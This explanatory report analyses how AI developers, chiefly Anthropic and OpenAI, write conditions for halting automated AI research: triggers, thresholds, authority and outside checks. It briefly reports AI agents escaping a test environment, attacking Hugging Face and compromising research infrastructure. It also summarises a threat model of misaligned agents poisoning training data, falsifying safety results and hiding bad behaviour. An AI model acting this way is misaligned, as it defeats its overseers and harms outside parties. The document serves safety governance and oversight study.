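# When AI developers would halt automated AI research: conditions, authority and verification

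## Automated AI research and the parts of a halting rule

AI companies improve their models by experiment. A researcher tries a change to the training data, learning algorithm or code on a small model, and keeps it for the next large model if it helps. During 2025 and 2026, the leading companies handed much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and work towards a goal for hours at a time. An automated AI research loop is a process in which agents propose, code, run and judge experiments, and the results feed into later AI systems. The imagined end point, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, is called recursive self-improvement.

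A halting criterion is a condition, written in advance, that requires a developer to stop or suspend a specified activity. For AI research, it belongs most naturally in a frontier safety policy, the rules a developer publishes for severe risks from its most capable models. A promise to stop if the work becomes too dangerous is not a halting criterion, because nobody could determine afterwards whether the condition had been met.

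### One turn of the loop

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tests each model it releases on a small task that involves most of these stages. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, without failing any of the correctness checks that the original code passes. Claude picks a change that might help, such as a more efficient way of moving data through memory, then rewrites the code, runs it and times it. If the new version is faster and passes the checks, Claude builds on it; otherwise it drops the idea and uses the failed run to choose the next one.

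In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup on this test, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure, which does not carry over to real training runs.

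People had fixed both the goal and the score in that test. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents also chose what to try. They worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. Humans still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

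OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps between a finding in a small experiment and a change to a product: writing evaluations, building the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catching bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and incorporating the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. Once trained, the new model can become the research agent for the next round, creating a feedback loop of uncertain strength. Chan and colleagues expect at least some speedup, but note that scarce computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real workplaces could dampen it. Anthropic has already met one such limit, with human review becoming a bottleneck as agents wrote more of its code.

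### How much of the work AI was doing by late 2026

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). The scale behind these figures comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. "Leads" means that the AI does most of the work while humans give high-level instructions and supervise, as Yang (2026) explains in a Chinese-language article on the same figures. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the research work and ran none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

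OpenAI instead measures agent runtime. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of runtime, for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent runtime had been below total human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, overstated the figure by presenting it as three days of research output per human day. The figure measures running time, including that of subagents launched by other agents, and an agent can spend hours on a dead end. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours, many of them simultaneous, for each eight-hour human day.

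OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents still needed a good deal of steering. Over the preceding six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

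People still mostly chose the direction of research, though one measurement suggests that this too was changing. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed models the work up to that moment, and had a separate Claude judge whether the model or the human had proposed the better next step. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time. This sample favors the model because Anthropic selected moments when the human had made a weak choice. On 127 other moments when the human's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

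### Why a company might want to stop

One worry is that progress may outrun testing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR put Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR's own *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Chan and colleagues call the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets the "oversight gap". The gap widens when agents produce more code and experiments than people can review, and when researchers who no longer do hands-on work lose the detailed knowledge they would need to spot an error. The other worry is that a flawed model may shape its successor. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer,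 Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent with misaligned goals could plant dangerous material in synthetic training data, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or keep quiet about bad behaviour in a model it is supposed to grade. Deliberate sabotage is the worst case, but rare faults in today's models could also compound from one generation to the next, and people would understand them less each time.

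Halting automated research also has drawbacks for safety. Agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and OpenAI pursues automated research partly because an automated researcher could work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing and 12% of the computing behind its AI-run research. Soni reports that the company considers this count conservative. A halt without exceptions would stop that safety work.

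### The seven parts

Anthropic writes that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Spelled out in more detail, a complete halting rule has seven parts. Each part has an example in the proposals and events of 2025 and 2026, but no single proposal or event includes all seven.

1. What is measured. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training, as Kaplan (2026) recounts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.
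2. The level. Clymer and colleagues put one threshold at the point where going without AI agents would cost a company more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers.
3. The standard of proof. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on "preliminary evidence" that the model may have critical cyber capabilities, without waiting for a final verdict.
4. What stops. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy.
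5. Who decides. OpenAI's account leaves the choice to scale, pause or deploy with "people"; a full rule would name the officer or the board.
6. What allows a restart. Under Pachocki's proposal a company could pass a limit on loss once its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.
7. Who checks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from outside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

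The standard of proof is the easiest of these to overlook, but it determines what happens when the evidence is mixed. If the rule requires proof of danger before stopping, the loop keeps running, whereas if it requires proof of safety before continuing, the loop halts. Mixed evidence is the normal case. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey behind the argument had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse.

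A checker needs a measure that the company cannot easily distort. Computing power is one candidate. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

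Many published statements have only some of the seven parts. Clymer and colleagues define the level with unusual precision, but they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a company that crosses one does not have to stop anything. OpenAI commits to respond to an unacceptable safety risk by, among other things, "slowing or stopping" development, but its statement includes no measure, level or outside check.

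### Kinds of trigger, kinds of halt

The trigger is the part of the rule that states what must be observed or expected for the rule to apply. A capability trigger depends on evidence of what one model can do, such as the evidence about Astra's cyber skills. It works only if testing finds the ability in time, and it can miss a quick succession of models if no single model is alarming.

A progress-rate trigger is meant for that situation. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper from the governance research centre GovAI with Pachocki among its many co-authors, lists a "speed limit on capabilities growth" among its options for policymakers. Pachocki's limits on loss are capability triggers, even though their purpose is to slow the pace, because each limit is a level that a single model reaches, however long it took to get there.

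An incident trigger depends on a harmful or unauthorised event. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Such an event is harder to dismiss than a test score, but the trigger works only after the harm has occurred and someone has noticed it.

A missing-safeguard trigger applies when a protection that the developer should have in place is absent, even without an incident or a surprising test result. For instance, Clymer and colleagues recommend that by the time agents automate most internal research, developers have robust tools to detect agents that misuse computing power. A company that made this recommendation binding would have to stop the work if its detection tools were late or broken. In practice, this kind of trigger tends to be tied to a capability level, which determines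 when the safeguard is due.

The scope of a halt can vary just as much. The narrowest halt ends a single training run. A wider one suspends a class of workloads, as OpenAI did with reinforcement learning on its newest models. A company can also forgo further scaling by building no model larger or more heavily trained than those it has. Pachocki's proposal aims at roughly this, but pretraining loss, as Kaplan points out, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A company could therefore respect the limit and still improve its models through reinforcement learning. Finally, a company can withhold release. This protects the public from misuse of the model but does little to the research loop, which runs on models inside the company whether or not they are released.

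Even a halt that covers internal work may let automated AI research continue if it names only one model, because researchers can switch to others. In the week after the August restrictions on Astra, the computing OpenAI allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed. Its researchers moved to other models, and the increase in computing for those models offset about 85% of the drop.

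## Anthropic's written conditions, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the ninth, version 3.4, in July 2026. In that time, its main condition for stopping changed from one about its own safeguards to one that depends on its competitors. The policy at first had no separate threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic added one in 2024, replaced it in February 2026, and reworded the replacement in April and July.

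### The promise of 2023

The first version sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safety procedures, by analogy with the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic committed to a missing-safeguard trigger, under which it would pause scaling, delay the deployment of new models, or both, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the procedures for the relevant level.

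A footnote defined scaling as broadly increasing the capabilities of AI systems, through either more computing power or better algorithms. A pause on scaling would therefore also cover automated AI research, since much of what research agents look for is better algorithms. When Anthropic announced the policy, it had not yet written the safety measures for ASL-4. It described the whole exercise as "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to write those measures before its models reached ASL-3.

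Anthropic publicly promoted its commitment to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the document. The public announcement was a little more guarded, saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety procedures fall behind. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contained this sentence. A later reviewer of the post thought the sentence might be technically true but noted that people had sometimes taken it as a broader claim about what Anthropic would do.

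### AI research becomes a threshold

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It now separated capability thresholds from the safeguards each required, and it added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic said it added this threshold because such systems could produce advances faster than the company could evaluate them, and because they might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. An older threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help, became a "checkpoint" that led to further testing but no longer automatically required stronger safeguards.

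The same update loosened the testing rules. Anthropic had been testing its models every three months and aiming to leave a sixfold scaling margin between a tested model and the dangerous level. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that, in one domain, it had not designed them to establish the margin. It judged the added risk minimal. The update lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic argued that the short interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. Those arguments are reasonable, but this was also an early case of Anthropic failing to meet a rule and then relaxing it.

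In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split the AI research threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The higher was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below because, it said, dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard had to guard against. Anthropic explained that the danger at AI R&D-4 came mostly from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, so protection against model theft mattered less at that level.

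Reaching AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to write an affirmative case identifying the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them, but would not by itself have stopped research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 despite that determination. It replaced the scheme two weeks later.

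### What version 3.0 removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the commitment to pause from the first version of the policy through 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It described a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

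Version 3.0 replaces the promise with a table that lists, for each capability threshold, Anthropic's own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to carrying out its plan regardless of what its competitors do. It treats the recommendations as a goal for its own planning and lobbying, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a given kind of harm is unlikely. They do not list specific controls, because Anthropic had found lists of controls for future models too rigid. Version 3.0 keeps the ASL labels only as names for protections already in place.

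Two new kinds of document accompany the table. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It says it will grade itself against them and try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had achieved two roadmap goals, including the launch of its "moonshot" security projects. By the summer it had become sceptical that isolated computer networks, another security goal, were feasible within one to two years, though it still planned to complete the first phase.

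Critics and defenders disagreed about whether the rewrite broke a promise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it did, and wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended the change. Its author, speaking personally and not for Anthropic, argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

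Both accounts can be right. Anthropic acted within its written powers, and people who had read the warning knew the promise might end. But the company had presented the pause to a government as perhaps the policy's most notable feature, which gave people reason to rely on it. If a developer can rewrite its halting condition alone, the condition is only a statement of what the developer currently intends.

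### The threshold in version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version when it updated its policy page on December 2. The relevant entry in the table covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, which it considers easier to assess and probably closer to its models' strengths.

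This version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that did 95% of the work and left the rest to people would not qualify.

The other is "dramatic acceleration". It requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in the aggregate capabilities of AI at twice the rate of two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest pace it has seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI made such contributions. The doubling must also plausibly come substantially from automated research or engineering, rather than from extra staff, computing power or general productivity. The trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration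 if it continues.

The word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already done, so a rule triggered by the benchmark would take effect too late. Anthropic relied on the word "expect" in November 2026 when it determined that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic supplies an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. The two gains multiply, for a ninefold effective scaleup: the new model is roughly what the old methods would have produced with nine times the computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and because each year's gain multiplies the last, the result is

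9 × 9 = 81.

At ninefold growth a year, effective scale doubles about every 3.8 months. At twice that pace, it would double about every 1.9 months and grow 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

Research agents can improve algorithms, but they cannot make a company's supply of chips grow faster, at least in the short run. If computing power in the example still grows threefold in the year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. The agents would therefore have to make three years' worth of algorithmic gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

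This is why Anthropic says that doubling the rate of progress "is not the same idea as" doubling researchers' productivity. In the most favourable case, doubling researchers' productivity also doubles the speed of algorithmic gains. Algorithms then improve ninefold in the year while computing power still grows threefold, for a total gain of 27-fold, or one and a half years of normal progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because twice as many ideas would have to share the same computing power for experiments, and researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. A company where AI had doubled every researcher's output could therefore still be well short of the threshold.

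### Rewording the trigger

Under version 3.0, Anthropic would consider the threshold met once a single model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. That was a capability trigger, whereas the acceleration test in version 3.4 is a progress-rate trigger.

Anthropic first reworded the sentence in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026). Readers had noticed that the sentence could refer either to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified that it meant the pace. Anthropic described this on its website as a minor update that did not significantly change the substance. It also called the April revisions mostly clarifications in the policy's changelog, but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent".

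In July Anthropic decided that AI progress would not meet its threshold if the overall pace was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Suppose the best past pace was ninefold a year, and that it would now have fallen to threefold as other sources of progress shrank, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because two years of threefold progress make ninefold, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend may well continue without speeding up, as long as the slowdown from other causes keeps offsetting AI's contribution. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

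The baseline also changed between February and July. In February it was a fixed period, 2018 to 2024. By July it was the fastest extended pace without significant AI contributions, so it now depends on when Anthropic thinks those contributions became significant. According to Zinner, Anthropic's August risk report was fairly confident that a speedup in 2025 had come from something other than AI. If that speedup lasted long enough to count as the baseline, the pace of progress would have to double from that faster pace. For example, if the faster pace were a hypothetical 27-fold a year, the threshold would be 729-fold instead of 81-fold.

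The obvious objection is that Anthropic redefined the trigger as its models approached it. The timing supports this objection, since METR considers it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the new wording took effect. The direction of the changes also partly supports it. In April Anthropic chose the more demanding of the two readings, and in July it excluded a situation that might otherwise have counted.

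Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording "harder to parse but fine". He was more concerned about the habit of changing thresholds. If a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects Anthropic or any other leading company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects them to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that a developer must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare write a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for relaxing a rule in response to a pending event, and he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think the case should not count.

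The evidence that Anthropic was trying to escape its own rule is weak. The February sentence was ambiguous, and under the productivity reading, a change that may have only a modest effect on AI progress would have met the threshold. Some of the changes made the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic no longer has to find one model responsible for the whole acceleration. Anthropic recorded its reasons in the changelog and gave the new threshold its own section in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Four months later it declared the threshold met under the new wording, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid it.

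Mowshowitz's procedural complaint stands regardless of motive. Once its board has approved a new version of the policy, Anthropic may publish it on the day it takes effect. There is no waiting period and no rule that an old threshold continues to apply to models already in training, so Anthropic could lawfully change a threshold the day before a model crossed it.

### What crossing the threshold requires

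Anthropic's plan for automated research does not include a halt. The company commits to completing its moonshot security projects and reaching an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It will run systematic alignment assessments that draw on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It also plans to make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined, and to report on this work with outside review.

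The industry recommendation is much harder to satisfy. A developer should make a strong argument that not even users backed by leading states, or malicious insiders with the highest access, including its chief executive, could do catastrophic harm with its models. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. Since AI systems might by then produce much of the evidence, Anthropic wants the analysis to consider whether they have manipulated it. A rule that stopped research until a developer had made this argument would be a powerful halting criterion, but Anthropic binds itself to it only in the circumstances described in Appendix A.

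### The three competitor scenarios

Appendix A describes three situations in which Anthropic has obligations that depend on its competitors' position. The first two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when the company has developed such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and must delay AI development and deployment as needed to get it. This is the closest the current policy comes to the 2023 promise. But the duty lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so if a rival catches up during the delay, Anthropic may resume without anyone having shown that its models are safe.

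"Competitors have strong safety measures" covers a closer race. Anthropic needs strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and must delay development and deployment until it does. The purpose is to prevent Anthropic from being less careful than its competitors.

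The "General upleveling" scenario applies when a single competitor has adopted a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but the scenario does not require a delay. It applies whether or not anyone has a highly capable model.

The two scenarios that require delay leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all close to automating their research, and two of the rivals can make a strong safety argument but the third cannot. The first duty does not apply because Anthropic is not alone in the lead, and the second does not apply because one competitor lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic might have to make some effort to copy a better safeguard, but it would have no duty to delay. This follows directly from the reasoning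 behind version 3.0, in which a careless rival is the main argument against stopping alone.

Work also continues if the evidence about competitors is merely suggestive. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that its rivals are far behind, or strong evidence that all of them are careful. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

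Another difficulty is that Appendix A refers to individual models, while the acceleration test can be met by a forecast about the overall pace of progress. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of such a forecast, although, as Zinner notes, the company's own uncertain assessment placed its newest released model below it. The "in the lead" scenario extends to models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", which may resolve the difficulty, but the policy sets no time limit for "imminently".

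### A pause Anthropic may choose

Anthropic writes that, outside the three scenarios, it "would strongly consider pausing" development, deployment or both to improve the safety of its models. The policy does not specify what would lead it to do so, how long a pause would last or what would end it. Because the commitment is only to consider a pause, Anthropic could comply by considering one briefly and deciding against it.

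The sentence reserves a freedom, as Anthropic's later clarification confirms. In April, the company explained that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and that this had also been true under version 3.0. Its chief executive has since called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He does favour slowing down. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

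### Version 3.4 against the seven parts

The automated research threshold provides the measure and the level of a halting rule, and Appendix A provides the duty to stop. Together, they address each of the seven headings at least in part.

| Part | What version 3.4 provides | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The ability to replace all research staff, or the pace of aggregate AI progress; no named test or index | In part |
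| The level | Replacement at up to five times the cost, or double both baselines | Yes |
| The standard of proof | A forecast can meet the threshold; a duty to delay needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors | Yes, but doubt favours continuing |
| What stops | "AI development and deployment", as needed | In part |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who need approval from above in some cases | Yes |
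| What allows a restart | A strong safety argument, parity with careful competitors, or loss of the lead | Yes |
| Who checks | Outside reviewers of certain Risk Reports, and a roughly annual outside review of procedure | In part |

Anthropic deliberately leaves out a specific test, writing that it cannot yet detail in advance which evaluations will settle whether a developer has passed a threshold. That is a fair account of the state of the science, but two careful people could apply the 81-fold example to the same company and disagree, because the policy does not name an index of "aggregate capabilities" that both could use.

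The annual external review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. Outside reviewers of Risk Reports can challenge the reasoning about risk, but the policy does not specifically require them to decide whether an Appendix A scenario applied.

The scope of the halt is less clear than it was in 2023. The original footnote counted algorithmic improvement as scaling, so a pause would have covered research on better algorithms. Appendix A has no comparable definition of "AI development". Anthropic could take the phrase to cover the thousands of agents running experiments on its internal platform, or to cover only the training of the next large model. The words "as needed" leave that choice to the company.

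## Written conditions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic must delay its work only when its competitors are far behind or equally careful. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, explicitly requires it to halt development once a model can automate AI research, although a separate clause allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor is careless. Google has thresholds for automated research but no instruction to halt.

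### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines AI self-improvement as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI had previously included it in a broader category, Model Autonomy, but separated it because AI capabilities might accelerate quickly in a way that is hard to track, with consequences that are hard to predict and perhaps irreversible.

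Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in 2026, but described it by the tasks it can complete rather than its effect on the whole research staff, so the announcement does not show whether a model has reached the threshold.

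OpenAI's entry for self-improvement at High lists only security controls, such as strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. For cybersecurity at the same level, OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. The self-improvement entry has no such requirement, although OpenAI separately asks for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model reaches High in any category. High therefore works mainly as an early warning, and automated research can continue between High and Critical. OpenAI writes that, by the time a model reaches High, the company will need to have made significant progress on the safety research and security required for Critical.

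OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research, shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI does not specify which research skills have to be superhuman, or what test would show it. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

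OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If the faster pace lasted four months, OpenAI would have built roughly four generations, or 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before the indicator applied. Three months and seven months are both defensible readings of "several months", and the difference between them is 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the indicator would be triggered too late.

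In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth in a normal year, its own threshold of twice the pace comes to 81-fold growth. Five times the pace gives

9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 59,049.

This comparison assumes that each generation increases effective scale by the same proportion, which OpenAI does not claim. It still shows that two thresholds can differ widely even when both could be described as "dramatic acceleration".

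OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2024, while Anthropic's can move. If the pace of progress had already doubled since 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI, and stayed there long enough to become Anthropic's new baseline, a further speedup of 2.5 times would reach OpenAI's threshold (2 × 2.5 = 5), and a further doubling would reach Anthropic's. Most of the gap between the two thresholds would have disappeared. A fixed baseline also leaves a company less room to argue about when the baseline period ended. But OpenAI requires the model to be "causing" the faster improvement, and does not explain how to separate the model's contribution from that of extra chips or staff.

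### The duty to halt

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" when a model reaches Critical capability, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not written that standard. Its detailed examples of safeguards were for High capability, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, noted that the company had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The halt therefore depends on both a capability level and the absence of specified safeguards. This is a fairly strong condition because development has to stop if OpenAI does nothing.

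To resume development, OpenAI would have to write a standard and then meet it. The restart condition itself requires only that the standard be written, but elsewhere in the framework OpenAI commits to having safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops any system with Critical capability. OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has been met, and the framework sets no minimum content for the standard.

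The scope is less certain, because "further development" could mean only further training of the model that crossed the threshold. That reading makes some sense for biological weapons, since a model that the company neither improves nor releases can do limited damage, but it makes little sense for self-improvement, where the danger comes from the model's work on its successors. OpenAI could stop training the model and still have thousands of copies of it designing the next one.

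Parts of the text support a wider reading. The heading of the section on Critical capabilities includes "internal use" as well as "further development", and the framework applies to agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the capability frontier. A sensible reader would conclude that a model capable of full research automation should not be running the research loop during a halt, but OpenAI does not state this explicitly.

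The halt also depends on OpenAI noticing that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the results. OpenAI will also test a version of a model during training if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. It promises extreme caution and additional safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. However, the entry that contains the halt describes what a model is capable of, not what OpenAI expects of it. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", is clearer because it explicitly includes expectations.

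### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's adjustment clause deals with marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already impose. It applies if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not adopt safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then change the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the situation has occurred, and it may make the change only if:

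- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the new policy split AI safety and security experts, several of whom commended OpenAI for publishing it at all. Fortune wrote that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than this. It applies only if the rival also lacks comparable safeguards, and it lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards but not drop them.

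The clause can shorten a halt even though it does not mention one. A halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, and it is easier to specify safeguards that meet a lower standard.

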